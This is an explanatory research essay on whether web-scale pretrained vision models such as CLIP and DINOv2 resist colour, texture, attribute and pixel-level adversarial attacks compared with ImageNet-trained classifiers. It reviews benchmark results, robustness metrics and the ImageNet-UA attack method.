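# Whether large-scale pretraining makes vision models resistant to colour, texture and attribute attacks

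## The models, the attacks and the question

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one of a set of named classes, such as "red fox" or "sea urchin". Most classifiers today are neural networks, and training adjusts their internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs fit a set of examples. For about a decade the usual examples came from ImageNet-1K, a collection of 1.28 million photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 classes. In supervised training, the network outputs a score for each class, and each step adjusts the weights slightly to raise the correct label's score relative to the others. After this training, ResNet-50, a common baseline in studies, classifies about 76% of ImageNet's held-out photographs correctly.

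Many newer systems start from a model already trained on a far larger collection of images, usually hundreds of millions or more from the web. Such models lose less accuracy than ImageNet-trained ones when the test images are sketches, artworks or unusual photographs. Nobody chose those images to make a particular model fail. It is much less clear that a larger training set helps against an adversary who searches for a change that does, such as turning a fox blue or giving it the texture of knitwear.

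### How the pretrained models learn

OpenAI released CLIP in 2021. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million images, each paired with the text that accompanied it online. One network, the image encoder, turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a second network does the same for text. CLIP's contrastive training compares every image with every text in a batch of 32,768 pairs, then adjusts both encoders so that the embeddings of true pairs become more similar and those of false pairs less similar. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way.

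The same comparison makes CLIP a classifier without any further training, a use known as zero-shot classification. The user writes a short text tₖ for each class k, for instance "A photo of a red fox." If u(x) is the embedding of image x and v(tₖ) the embedding of the text, the rule is

predicted class = the k with the largest cos(u(x), v(tₖ)).

The best CLIP model reached 76.2% on ImageNet this way, matching the original ResNet-50 without using any of the labelled training photographs. Using the template "A photo of a …" instead of the bare class name added 1.3 points, and averaging over 80 templates added another 3.5. Radford and colleagues point out that the text embeddings act as the weights of a linear classifier, which scores each class by a weighted sum of the image's features. To fool it, an attacker has to turn u(x) until it is closer to another class's text embedding than to the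 correct one.

SigLIP 2 (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) keeps the paired encoders but treats each image-text combination as a separate yes-or-no question. It also adds captioning and image-only training tasks, and draws on a collection of 10 billion images.

DINOv2, from Meta, uses no text. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) train a "student" network to reproduce the output of a "teacher" network when the two receive different crops of the same image. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, so training needs no outside labels. In a second task, the student must match the teacher's features for image patches that are hidden from the student. Because the resulting features have no class names attached, researchers usually classify images by freezing the encoder and training a linear classifier on top with ImageNet's labels. The largest DINOv2 model scores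 86.5% on ImageNet with this method.

DINOv2's training data complicate the contrast with ImageNet training. Oquab and colleagues built their set of 142 million images by taking several curated collections and retrieving similar pictures from 1.2 billion web images. The curated collections included the ImageNet-1K training photographs and the larger ImageNet-21K (the paper writes ImageNet-22k), which has about 14 million images. So DINOv2 was trained on ImageNet pictures without their labels, and the linear classifier was then trained with the labels.

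### What the attacker may change

Let F be a classifier and x an image with correct label y, which F gets right. The perturbation set S(x) contains every altered version of x that the attacker may use. An adversarial example is an image x′ with

x′ ∈ S(x) and F(x′) ≠ y.

Worst-case accuracy is the share of test images for which F classifies every member of S(x) correctly. It therefore depends on what S(x) contains, and a photograph of a red fox in long grass shows how much that can vary.

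Most of the research literature uses an Lp ball. Under the L∞ version with a bound of 4/255,

S(x) = {x + δ : |δᵢ| ≤ 4/255 for every i},

where i runs over the red, green and blue values of each pixel. On a scale of 0 to 255, each value may move by at most four steps, independently of its neighbours. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives the attacker 150,528 numbers to set, all tiny. The fox looks the same as before, perhaps with a faint grain.

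A colour mapping gives an attacker far fewer choices than separate pixel changes, but it allows far larger changes. *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) replaces the separate δᵢ with one function c that acts on every pixel's colour, so that (x₁, …, xₙ) becomes (c(x₁), …, c(xₙ)). If c turns a certain orange into pink, it does so everywhere, and the fox keeps its outline and shading. No colour may move too far, and similar colours must move in similar ways. *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2018) uses an even simpler set of changes, rotating all the hues by one amount and shifting the saturation by another while leaving brightness alone. Changing only these two numbers can produce a green fox that lies far outside the Lp ball.

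Texture attacks add surface patterns from outside the original image. The tAdv attack in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) takes texture from other images through style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. The fox keeps its outline, but its fur might look like bark. The ImageNet-UA benchmark in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) includes an attack called Wood, which lays concentric rings over the image. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues write the set of images an attack can produce from x as S(x) = {A(x, δ) : ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε}. For Wood, A is the procedure that draws the rings and δ holds its settings, so the Lp bound limits the settings rather than the pixels.

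An attribute edit has the same form, with a generative model in place of A. The settings now represent changes such as a thicker winter coat, a sitting pose or an open mouth. This set is the hardest to define, because its contents depend on what the generator produces for a given setting, and the formula doesn't prevent the generator from producing a different animal.

Attackers also differ in what they can learn about F. With white-box access, they have the weights and can compute gradients, which measure how each input value affects the model's error. The standard white-box method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes a small step in the direction that raises the error, then moves the result back to the nearest point of the allowed set. It repeats this many times, ideally from several random starting points, and keeps the image with the highest error. *Towards Deep Learning Models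 Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made the classic case for PGD.

With black-box access, the attacker can only submit images and read the outputs. In a transfer attack, they run a white-box attack on a substitute model and try the resulting images on the target. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, attacked a mid-sized zero-shot CLIP model (ViT-B/32, 63.40% on clean ImageNet) with L∞ changes of up to 8/255. A white-box iterative attack reduced its accuracy to zero on 1,000 images. A black-box attack reduced accuracy to 41.00%. The same iterative method, transferred from a substitute, left it at 62.80%, a result that on its own could make CLIP look nearly immune.

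### Whether the label survives

A perturbation within an Lp ball of radius 4/255 is so small that it rarely puts the correct label in doubt. Changes to colour, texture or attributes can alter what the image shows, so the definition of an adversarial example needs another condition. People must still put the altered image in its original class, which Hosseini and Poovendran write as Ω(x′) = Ω(x), where Ω is human vision. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) makes this testable by comparing the label that most human annotators give before and after the change.

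They also require that people not notice the alteration, which is a separate and much stricter condition. In their study, 346 participants rated images from six published attacks, three based on colour and three on image generators, and none of the six passed as unmodified. A semantic attack can still be valid when people notice the change. A blue fox has obviously been altered, but it is still a fox, so a classifier that answers "teapot" is wrong.

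A white fox is less simple, because ImageNet has a separate class for the Arctic fox. Whether a recolouring preserves the label depends on the list of labels as well as the picture, and fruit is the best example. Lewis, Pearson and Khuu (2013), in *The Color "Fruit"*, treat colour as central to the identity of most fruits. A yellow banana recoloured green is still a banana, so the attack is legitimate under ImageNet's labels. It may not be under a grocer's labels. *Fruit Ripeness Classification* (2022) describes a system that distinguishes seven grades of banana ripeness partly by colour, and under those grades the green banana belongs to a different class. ImageNet has a similar case in the Granny Smith apple. *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) reports that an ImageNet-trained network became less confident in that label as the picture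 faded to grey. A person wouldn't call a bright red apple a Granny Smith either, so a model that changes its answer when the apple is recoloured red is behaving correctly.

Texture attacks have a similar problem with the sea urchin, another ImageNet class, because its spines are both its surface pattern and most of its outline. Replacing them with smooth leather leaves a ball, which some people would still call an urchin and many wouldn't. Other classes depend even more on texture. *Robust Contrastive Learning Using Negative Samples with Diminished Semantics* (2021) tested a ResNet-50 on images reduced to texture and found accuracy above 50% on 15 classes, such as window screen and rapeseed, whose shape is often poorly defined. Accuracy was under 2.5% on 343 other classes. A retexturing attack can therefore be a fair test for foxes but meaningless for window screens.

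When an attack does change the correct label, the usual scoring counts a model as wrong for following the change and right for keeping the old label. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) calls the second case an invariance adversarial example. No formula can determine whether the label has changed, so researchers have to show the altered images to people. If a study of colour or texture attacks skips this step, it is unclear how many of its reported successes are real.

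### Random changes, fixed test sets and searches

Papers use "semantic robustness" for at least three different measurements, which can give very different results. The clearest example is a hue-shifting experiment by Hosseini and Poovendran on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Their VGG16 network had 93.6% accuracy on the unaltered test images. A single random hue shift fooled it on a little over 14% of images. When the attacker could try up to 1,000 random shifts of hue and saturation per image, stopping at the first that worked, accuracy fell to 5.7%. The second test also changed saturation, but most of the difference presumably comes from the retries. The first test roughly measures average-case accuracy, and the second approaches worst-case accuracy.

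Other tests use a fixed set of edited images, so every model faces the same pictures. *ColorBench* (2025), which tests models that answer questions about pictures, includes nine recoloured versions of each starting image, with human experts removing the unnatural ones. Its images are not selected for making models fail. *ImageNet-D* (2024) generates objects with unusual backgrounds, textures and materials, such as a knitted backpack, and keeps the hard cases, ideally images on which all the tested models fail. CLIP did well on the full pool before this selection. The selection makes the final set resemble a transfer attack, but it doesn't include a new search for images that fool each model tested later.

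In the strict sense, an attack must search for images that make the given model fail. Finding one shows that the model is vulnerable, but a better search might succeed where another found nothing, so measured accuracy under attack is an upper limit on the true worst-case accuracy. The thousand random tries above were a crude search. A gradient-based search could be expected to do more damage only where the allowed changes are described by more than two numbers.

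### What counts as doing better

The question is whether a model with large-scale pretraining keeps more of its accuracy than an ImageNet-trained model when an attack searches through changes to colour, texture or attributes that preserve the label. Any of three choices can change the answer.

"ImageNet-trained" should mean trained on ImageNet-1K alone, but published baselines were often trained first on ImageNet-21K, which is more than ten times as large. The classifier on top of the encoder also varies. CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder scores 75.5% on ImageNet as a zero-shot classifier, according to the comparison by Tschannen and colleagues, and 84.3% with a linear classifier trained on ImageNet labels, according to Oquab and colleagues. The encoder is the same in both cases, so the last layer accounts for the difference of nearly nine points. An attack targets the encoder and classifier together,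 so results for one version need not hold for the other. Some models have no standard classifier. *CanViT* (2026) notes that DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, came with an ImageNet classifier only for its largest model, and describes new ones trained for five smaller versions, so two studies of "DINOv3" may well have attacked different classifiers.

The third choice is how to compare models whose clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on unaltered images, was unequal to begin with. The raw drop is clean accuracy minus accuracy under attack. The relative drop divides that difference by clean accuracy. These can rank two models in opposite orders, as the figures from Wang and colleagues show for a one-step gradient attack with an L∞ bound of 8/255:

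| ViT-B/32 model | Clean accuracy | Under attack | Raw drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 78.73% | 22.00% | 56.73 points | 72.1% |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 63.40% | 10.20% | 53.20 points | 83.9% |

By raw drop CLIP is slightly more robust. By relative drop it is clearly less so, and it also ends with fewer correct answers. (The attacked figures come from a random 1,000 images, so the decimals shouldn't be taken seriously.)

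A model's raw drop cannot exceed its clean accuracy. In the same experiments, a stronger attack reduced both the supervised ResNet-50 and its CLIP counterpart to zero accuracy. Their raw drops therefore equalled their clean accuracies, 76.13 and 59.85 points, which made the better classifier look more fragile. The relative drop is a more sensible measure here, at 100% for both. It is the share of initially correct answers that the attack overturns, provided that images the model already got wrong still count as wrong.

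Relative drops can also mislead, because a less accurate model tends to be right on the easier photographs. The two percentages then cover different images, and the weaker model may get an easier test. Effective robustness, which measures accuracy beyond what clean accuracy predicts, is one way to adjust for such differences under natural shift. For attacks, it is simpler to score both models only on photographs that both classify correctly, although this leaves out the harder images that only one of them got right.

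## Why robustness to natural shift need not carry over to attacks

The argument against expecting scale to make vision models resistant to attacks has three premises. Training on web-scale data lowers error under natural distribution shift. Low average error does not limit the error an attacker can cause by searching for alterations that fool the model. Pretraining losses average over ordinary examples and include no term for the worst altered version of an image. If all three hold, a model's success on sketches and artworks is no reason to expect it to withstand an adversary.

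This argument removes a reason to be confident that pretrained models resist attacks, but it doesn't show that they fail. A model can have a property that nobody trained it for, so only testing these models with attacks can show that they fail.

### How much web-scale training helps under natural shift

A better classifier usually does better on shifted images too, so a comparison of raw accuracies mixes two effects. Effective robustness separates them. Researchers fit a curve β to a set of ImageNet-trained models, so that β(a) is the shifted accuracy to expect from a model with ImageNet accuracy a. For a new model f, the effective robustness is

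ρ(f) = acc_shift(f) − β(acc_ImageNet(f)).

The curve is usually a straight line on the logit scale, where logit(a) = ln(a/(1 − a)). Then β(a) = expit(w · logit(a) + b), where expit is the inverse of logit, and w and b come from a regression.

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues, which they call RoZ (Robustness on Zero-shot), supplies figures for an example. Their ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 scores 76.13% on ImageNet and 35.05% on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, patterns and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder scores 59.85% and 60.51%. Suppose the standard ResNet-50 lies exactly on the curve. Since β rises with accuracy, it must be below 35.05% at CLIP's ImageNet accuracy, so CLIP's effective robustness is more than 60.51 − 35.05 = 25.46 points. An actual estimate needs a slope. Taking w = 1 purely for illustration, b is −0.62 − 1.16 = −1.78, the curve predicts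 expit(0.40 − 1.78) ≈ 20% for CLIP, and ρ comes to about 40 points. (ImageNet-R has a fifth of ImageNet's classes, which probably makes it easier. Careful studies compute both accuracies on the same classes.)

CLIP's advantage varies by dataset. With the ViT-B/32 encoder, CLIP scores 69.29% on ImageNet-R, compared with 44.69% for the standard model, and 42.42% on ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 32.55%. The two are level at about 44% on ObjectNet, which shows objects from odd viewpoints against random backgrounds. CLIP is slightly behind on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Because CLIP is 15 points less accurate on ImageNet, matching the standard model elsewhere still counts as effective robustness, but its large gains in raw accuracy are on images in a different style.

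Radford and colleagues reported that zero-shot CLIP shrank the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under distribution shift by up to 75%. Newer encoders have improved further. *DINOv3* (2025) reports gains over DINOv2 of 10 points on ImageNet-R, 6 on ImageNet-Sketch and 13 on ObjectNet.

### Where the gain comes from

CLIP differs from an ordinary ImageNet classifier in several ways, and Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the effects of these differences in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training photographs, then trained one model to match the images with this text, as CLIP does, and another on the same images with class labels. Both models followed roughly the same trend under natural shift, and neither came close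 to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP.

A second experiment removed most of the language from training. Fang and colleagues started from YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP training does produce effective robustness. They took a network pretrained on the images alone and fine-tuned it with labels found by searching the captions for class names. It reached 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, against 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP trained on the same collection. Dataset size alone doesn't explain the robustness gain either, since earlier work had found that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged.

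Fang and colleagues conclude that more varied training data is the main cause of CLIP's robustness to natural shift. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) examined more models and likewise found that CLIP models pretrained on web collections were robust to natural shift, while those pretrained on captioned ImageNet photographs were not. "Scale" in the first premise therefore mostly means the variety of data scraped from the web.

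That variety may include the test images themselves, or close copies. Wang and colleagues raise this objection, but their check is limited because OpenAI has not released CLIP's training set. They used a public Flickr collection as a stand-in, and accuracy on ImageNetV2 fell when they removed test images that resembled images in the collection.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, ran a much better test by retraining CLIP. For each picture in ImageNet-Sketch, they deleted every web image that was more similar to it than any ImageNet training image was. This removed 8.3 million of 201 million images. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.21% to 44.78%, whereas the trend for ImageNet-trained models predicts about 14%. The deleted images therefore account for about five points of CLIP's lead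 of more than thirty.

But the deletion left millions of other drawings in place. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) describes what happens without them. Its authors trained a classifier to tell photographs from renditions and applied it to a web collection of 200 million images. At least 7.9% were renditions, against at least 0.4% of ImageNet. They then trained CLIP on 57 million images that the classifier had marked as natural, and again on 57 million random ones:

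| Training images | Average on natural-image tests | Average on rendition tests |
|---|---|---|
| 57 million natural | 36.88% | 21.98% |
| 57 million random | 37.62% | 40.66% |
| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 37.28% | 40.48% |

The two studies are compatible. CLIP can recognise test sketches without having trained on near-copies of them, but only if its training data includes many sketches.

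A different objection concerns the yardstick. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, point out that ImageNet accuracy is a home test for ImageNet models and an away test for CLIP. When they used a test set drawn from YFCC as the reference instead, ImageNet models appeared to be the more robust ones. Their remedy predicts shifted accuracy from two reference tests, one per training source:

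β(x, y) = expit(wₓ · logit(x) + w_y · logit(y) + b).

For models trained on LAION, a public web collection, average effective robustness was 5.96 points under the old measure and about zero under the new one. The new formula also fits the ImageNet-R results better, explaining 98% of the variation in accuracy (on the logit scale), compared with 22% for the old one.

This removes the reason to credit a web-trained model with a special ability beyond being good at the sort of images it was trained on. The model still gets more sketches right than an ImageNet model does, which matters to a user who needs to classify sketches. The first premise therefore holds in a modest form, but it gives little reassurance about attacks, since an attacker can look for precisely the appearances that the training data lack.

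### A low error rate and a thousand tries

Suppose that 1% of random recolourings of a fox photograph fool a model. One random recolouring leaves the model right with probability 0.99. If the attacker can draw n recolourings independently and needs only one success, the probability that every attempt fails is

0.99ⁿ, which for n = 1,000 is about 0.00004.

If a model classifies 99% of random recolourings correctly and its errors are independent, an attacker who tries 69 recolourings has an even chance of fooling it, and one who tries 300 has about a 95% chance. The model's chance of withstanding 1,000 tries is roughly one in 23,000. So a model can be 99% accurate on random recolourings and still be almost certain to fail against an attacker who can make many tries, even without access to gradients.

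The calculation is exact for one photograph with a 1% failure rate. Studies usually report something else, an average over many photographs. Let p(x) be the share of recolourings that fool the model on image x. Then

average-case accuracy = the mean of 1 − p(x),
accuracy after n independent tries = the mean of (1 − p(x))ⁿ.

If every image has p(x) = 0.01, the fraction that survives 1,000 tries is about 0.00004. This is the lowest survival rate possible with a 1% average error, because spreading the same error unevenly across images can only raise it. If half the images have p(x) = 0.02 and the rest have zero, about half survive. If one image in a hundred fails under every recolouring and the rest fail under none, accuracy stays at 99% however long the attacker continues. A 1% average error is therefore compatible with nearly any result under search, as the second premise states.

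Real models seem to lie between the extremes. In Hosseini and Poovendran's hue-shifting experiment, the model failed on 14% of tries. If that rate had been the same for every image, essentially none would still have been classified correctly after 1,000 tries. Accuracy was actually 5.7%, so some images were evidently much harder to attack successfully than others, though the longer test also varied saturation.

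Tries are also not independent when each is a small change from the one before. Neighbouring colours tend to get the same answer, so a thousand such tries may be no more likely to find a failure than a few dozen independent ones. In a gradient search, the dependence helps the attacker, because each step uses what the last one revealed. The search can reach a harmful image that random sampling would practically never find, so even a measured failure rate of zero on random changes would not show that the model resists attacks.

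### What pretraining rewards, and whether data can cover the changes

Pretraining minimises an average. With L as the loss, the objective has the form

minimise the mean over x of L(x).

The adversarial training method of Mądry and colleagues puts a search inside that average:

minimise the mean over x of the maximum of L(x′) for x′ in S(x).

The third premise is true as a description of the losses. CLIP's matching of images and texts, SigLIP 2's yes-or-no version of it and DINOv2's student-teacher task all have the first form. DINOv2 draws its crops of each image at random rather than choosing the most harmful one.

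The best reply to this argument is that the missing worst-case term may not matter for colour and style. Under a bound of 4/255, each of a picture's 150,528 numbers can take nine values. That makes 9 to the power of 150,528 possible images, and no collection could contain a useful fraction of them. A change of hue and saturation has only two numbers. At 100 settings for each, there are 10,000 combinations, and several hundred million web images might well include something close to most of them for a common object. If the training data cover the possible changes densely, an attacker can find few that are unlike the training data, and minimising the ordinary average loss gives much of the protection that a worst-case term would.

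The results on renditions give this reply some support, since training on a style improved accuracy on that style. Replacing 13 million training photographs with 13 million renditions nearly doubled accuracy on rendition tests and barely reduced it on natural images.

The training data has to cover changes in colour, texture and other attributes for each class separately. The web has many blue cars and many red foxes but few blue foxes, so to recognise a blue fox the model has to combine what it learned about blue things with what it learned about foxes. Mayilvahanan and colleagues leave open a very similar question, whether CLIP could learn to recognise sketches of dogs from sketches of cats and photographs of dogs. In their data, CLIP correctly classified about 35% of test sketches with no close counterpart in its training set, and up to 69% of those with a duplicate there. An attacker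 can exploit this weakness by choosing changes that the training data rarely covers for a given class.

Captions may reduce colour invariance. If a batch contains a red apple and a green apple, each captioned with its colour, CLIP's loss rewards the image encoder for giving them different embeddings. The embeddings then have to encode colour, and the loss does not guarantee that the model's choice between "apple" and "tomato" will stay the same when the colour changes.

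Two sets of measurements are relevant to the reply, though neither used changes optimised against the model. Galindo and Faria, in *Understanding CLIP Robustness*, added wave patterns of different frequencies to images and compared CLIP ViT-B/32 with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. A low-frequency pattern varies slowly across the picture, like a broad tint or shadow, and a high-frequency one looks like fine grain. CLIP was more robust than the ResNet to the highest frequencies and less robust to the lowest. If web data protected well against smooth, simple changes, we would expect the opposite. However, the models also differ in architecture, since CLIP ViT-B/32 is a transformer and ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, so pretraining may not be the cause.

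RoZ includes brightness and contrast changes, each described by a single number. Under brightness changes, CLIP kept a smaller share of its clean accuracy than the standard model with ResNet-50 (84% against 89%) and a larger share with ViT-B/32 (91% against 86%). Under contrast changes, CLIP kept a larger share than the standard model with ResNet-50 and a smaller share with ViT-B/32. These figures show no consistent benefit or harm from pretraining.

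The coverage reply is coherent, but there is little evidence for it on simple colour-like changes. Attacks can test it. If it is right, pretrained models should hold up better when an attacker searches over a few natural-looking settings than when the attacker searches over pixels, where the results are already clear.

### Pixel attacks on CLIP and on standard models

Wang and colleagues attacked standard and CLIP versions of four encoders on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with L∞ changes of up to 8/255. Two of their white-box methods, BIM and MIM, take repeated gradient steps, much as PGD does. Both reduced every CLIP model's accuracy to 0%, while the standard ResNets kept at most 0.1% and the standard vision transformers (ViTs) between 0.5% and 2.1%. A third method, DeepFool, moves an image toward the nearest boundary between classes. It also reduced every CLIP model to 0%, but left the standard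 ViT-B/32 at 9.3% and the standard ViT-B/16 at 3.7%.

It's hard to tell which model is more fragile from accuracies this close to zero, but the size of the change needed to fool each one helps. For ViT-B/32 under BIM, the median change was 0.004 for the standard model and 0.001 for CLIP, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1. One step in an ordinary 8-bit image file is 1/255, or about 0.004, so the median change that fooled CLIP was about a quarter of a step, too small for such a file to store.

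The models separate more clearly under NES, a black-box attack. It estimates the gradient by querying the model with randomly altered copies of the image and comparing the scores. Wang and colleagues ran it for 12 iterations:

| Encoder | Standard, clean | Standard, NES | Share kept | CLIP, clean | CLIP, NES | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.13% | 57.9% | 76% | 59.85% | 30.5% | 51% |
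| ResNet-101 | 76.20% | 57.5% | 75% | 62.32% | 36.2% | 58% |
| ViT-B/32 | 78.73% | 72.0% | 91% | 63.40% | 41.0% | 65% |
| ViT-B/16 | 84.20% | 75.5% | 90% | 66.94% | 42.8% | 64% |

CLIP's lower clean accuracy doesn't explain the difference, since CLIP also keeps a smaller share of that accuracy under attack. Prompt wording doesn't explain it either, since a version of CLIP with automatically learned prompts scored within three points of the original on all four encoders.

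Twelve iterations of NES is a short search that misses many successful attacks. The standard ViT-B/32 keeps 72.0% accuracy under NES but only 2.1% under BIM, a white-box attack. The table is therefore safer to read as a measure of how quickly a weak attack makes progress than as an estimate of worst-case accuracy.

Another problem is that the standard ViTs in RoZ were probably pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which has some 14 million labelled images, so they are a poor stand-in for small-scale training. Wang and colleagues describe their standard models as trained on the ImageNet-1K competition data and mention no earlier pretraining, but an accuracy of 84.20% is high for a ViT-B/16 with only that training. The first published models of this design reached about 78% from ImageNet-1K alone and about 84% when they started from ImageNet-21K. This doubt doesn't apply to the ResNets, since 76% is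 the usual result of ImageNet-1K training. CLIP has a large deficit under NES in the ResNet comparison too, so the finding holds, though the gap is smaller than the ViT results suggest.

CLIP did better in other results from the same benchmark. On CIFAR-10, NES left CLIP's ResNet-50 with 17.7% accuracy and the standard ResNet-50, with a linear classifier fitted to its features, with 1.1%. For the ResNet-101 pair, the figures were 33.9% and 3.0%. CLIP's ResNets also kept a larger share of their accuracy on ImageNet when the attack images came from a substitute model. This is unsurprising, because the substitute was a ResNet-152, which is similar to the standard ResNets, and attacks tend to transfer best between similar models. The CIFAR-10 results are stronger evidence, and they suggest that CLIP's weakness under short black-box searches depends on the task, and perhaps on how well each model's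 features suit it.

The standard ViT-B/16's 91.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under BIM looks like a failed measurement, because the same model scored 0% under DeepFool. A model that could withstand one gradient attack this well would be unlikely to fail completely against another, so gradient masking or a fault in the test is the more likely explanation.

*Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) confirms the white-box result with a longer search. The baseline for its proposed defense, an unmodified CLIP ViT-B/16, averaged 61.4% clean accuracy on eight datasets. After 100 steps of PGD with a bound of 4/255, half the bound in RoZ, its accuracy was 0.0% on all eight. Because the paper's baseline is CLIP, we still don't know how much accuracy SigLIP 2 or DINOv3 would keep. DINOv3 does have the best results among the encoders in its own comparison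 on ImageNet-C, a set of noise, blur, weather and similar corruptions on which RoZ found CLIP behind the standard models. Newer pretraining has evidently improved average-case accuracy on synthetic changes too, but by the second premise, that alone tells us little about attacks.

### The claim that CLIP outlasts a robust model

One published comparison seems to contradict this. In *Foundation Model-Oriented Robustness*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) wanted to use CLIP to check whether altered images keep their labels, so they tested how easily an attacker could fool it. They report that CLIP was more robust to the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) than XCiT-L12, a transformer trained specifically to resist attacks.

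In its basic form, FGSM moves every colour value by the full allowance in a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL).

The gradient describes the loss only near x. If the loss curves, a full-size step in that direction can overshoot the images that would fool the model, which then looks robust because the attack was weak. In RoZ, FGSM left a large CLIP ResNet with 62.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while BIM, with the same bound and more steps, reduced its accuracy to zero.

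Zhang and colleagues appear to have repeated the step, since they give results at intervals up to step 80. What they report is the probability that each model assigned to the true class and to the attacker's target class:

| Step | CLIP, true class | CLIP, target | XCiT-L12, true class | XCiT-L12, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| 60 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
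| 80 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.52 |

XCiT gave the target class a higher probability than the true one by step 40, while CLIP did so only between steps 60 and 80. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that continuing the attack eventually changes CLIP's decision too. They call the experiments quick, and report neither accuracy over a test set nor a limit on the size of the change to the image. Class probabilities also depend on how sharply each model scales its scores, so a slower change in probability doesn't necessarily mean that the attacker had to alter the image more. Compared with the accuracies of 0% under stated bounds, this is very weak evidence that CLIP is robust.

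The suggested protection, gradient masking, is even weaker. It is meant to keep attackers from exploiting CLIP's weights, but the NES attack uses no gradients from the model, and in 12 iterations it turned more than a third of CLIP ViT-B/32's correct answers into wrong ones.

### Words printed on the picture

RoZ includes a test in which the attacker needs no computation. For each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, Wang and colleagues chose a wrong class at random and printed its name on the picture in eight fixed places. A photograph of toilet paper might carry the word "mortarboard". People can still see what the object is, so the original label is still correct. A CIFAR-10 version of the test uses four places.

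Across both sets, Wang and colleagues report that CLIP's average accuracy was 34.7 points lower than that of the standard models. Averaging their published results for the four matched encoders gives a slightly larger gap, about 37 points. Part of the gap existed before any text was added. The standard ResNet-50 fell from 76.13% on clean ImageNet to 68.66% with the printed words, a loss of 7 points, while CLIP's ResNet-50 fell from 59.85% to 22.61%, a loss of 37. So about 16 points of the 46-point gap between these two models come from unequal clean accuracy, and the other 30 come from the words.

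CLIP's ResNet-50 answered with the printed class on 40% of the pictures, while the standard model did so on 0.03%, so clutter alone doesn't explain CLIP's errors. A bigger encoder didn't help. The largest CLIP ResNet in the test answered with the printed class on 50% of pictures, although it was the most accurate CLIP model on clean images.

The likely cause is the pretraining itself. Many web pictures contain writing that matches their caption, so reading it lowers CLIP's loss. This counts against the hope that broad data will cover an attacker's options, because CLIP saw plenty of pictures containing words and learned from them to treat the words as evidence of the class. An ImageNet-trained network, which had almost no reason to learn to read, was much harder to fool in this way.

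## Attacks optimised against the model: the ImageNet-UA evidence

If web data covers simple, natural-looking changes well, a pretrained model should cope better with an attacker who is limited to such changes than with one who can set every pixel. ImageNet-UA comes closer to testing this than the pixel benchmarks do, and its headline result favours pretraining. DINOv2 has the highest score in the main results of Kaufmann and colleagues, ahead even of models trained specifically to resist attacks. (They rebuilt the benchmark in 2023 with new attacks and a new score, so these results aren't comparable with those of the 2019 original.)

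The "UA" in ImageNet-UA stands for unforeseen adversaries. The attacker has white-box access to the model. The defender can train the model in any way that doesn't involve the test attacks, but can't block access to the gradients. These rules suit a comparison of pretrained models, since nobody trained CLIP or DINOv2 to resist any of these attacks.

### How an attack works

As in the Wood example earlier, each attack is a function A of a photograph x and a list of settings δ, called latent variables:

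x_adv = A(x, δ), where ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

A has to be differentiable so that the attacker can calculate how a tiny change in any entry of δ would alter the image and, in turn, the classifier's loss. The attacker can then run ordinary PGD on the settings of an image effect instead of the pixels. In each round, the attacker computes A(x, δ), backpropagates through the classifier and A to find the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, and adjusts δ. The search starts from random settings and takes 80 to 100 rounds, depending on the attack.

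The Wood attack starts from the function sin(√(u² + v²)), where u and v are the horizontal and vertical distances from a centre. The function rises and falls with distance from the centre, so it draws rings like those of a sawn tree trunk. The attack lays these rings over the photograph, so that a person sees, for example, a fox behind wood grain. The latent variables move and bend the rings by altering the inputs to the sine function, and PGD searches for the values that do the most damage to the classifier's answer. At medium strength, no entry of δ may exceed 0.05.

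Glitch imitates a faulty screen. It greys out the picture, cuts it into horizontal bars, and shifts the red, green and blue channels separately within each bar, which leaves coloured fringes. The attack uses PGD to optimise the shifts.

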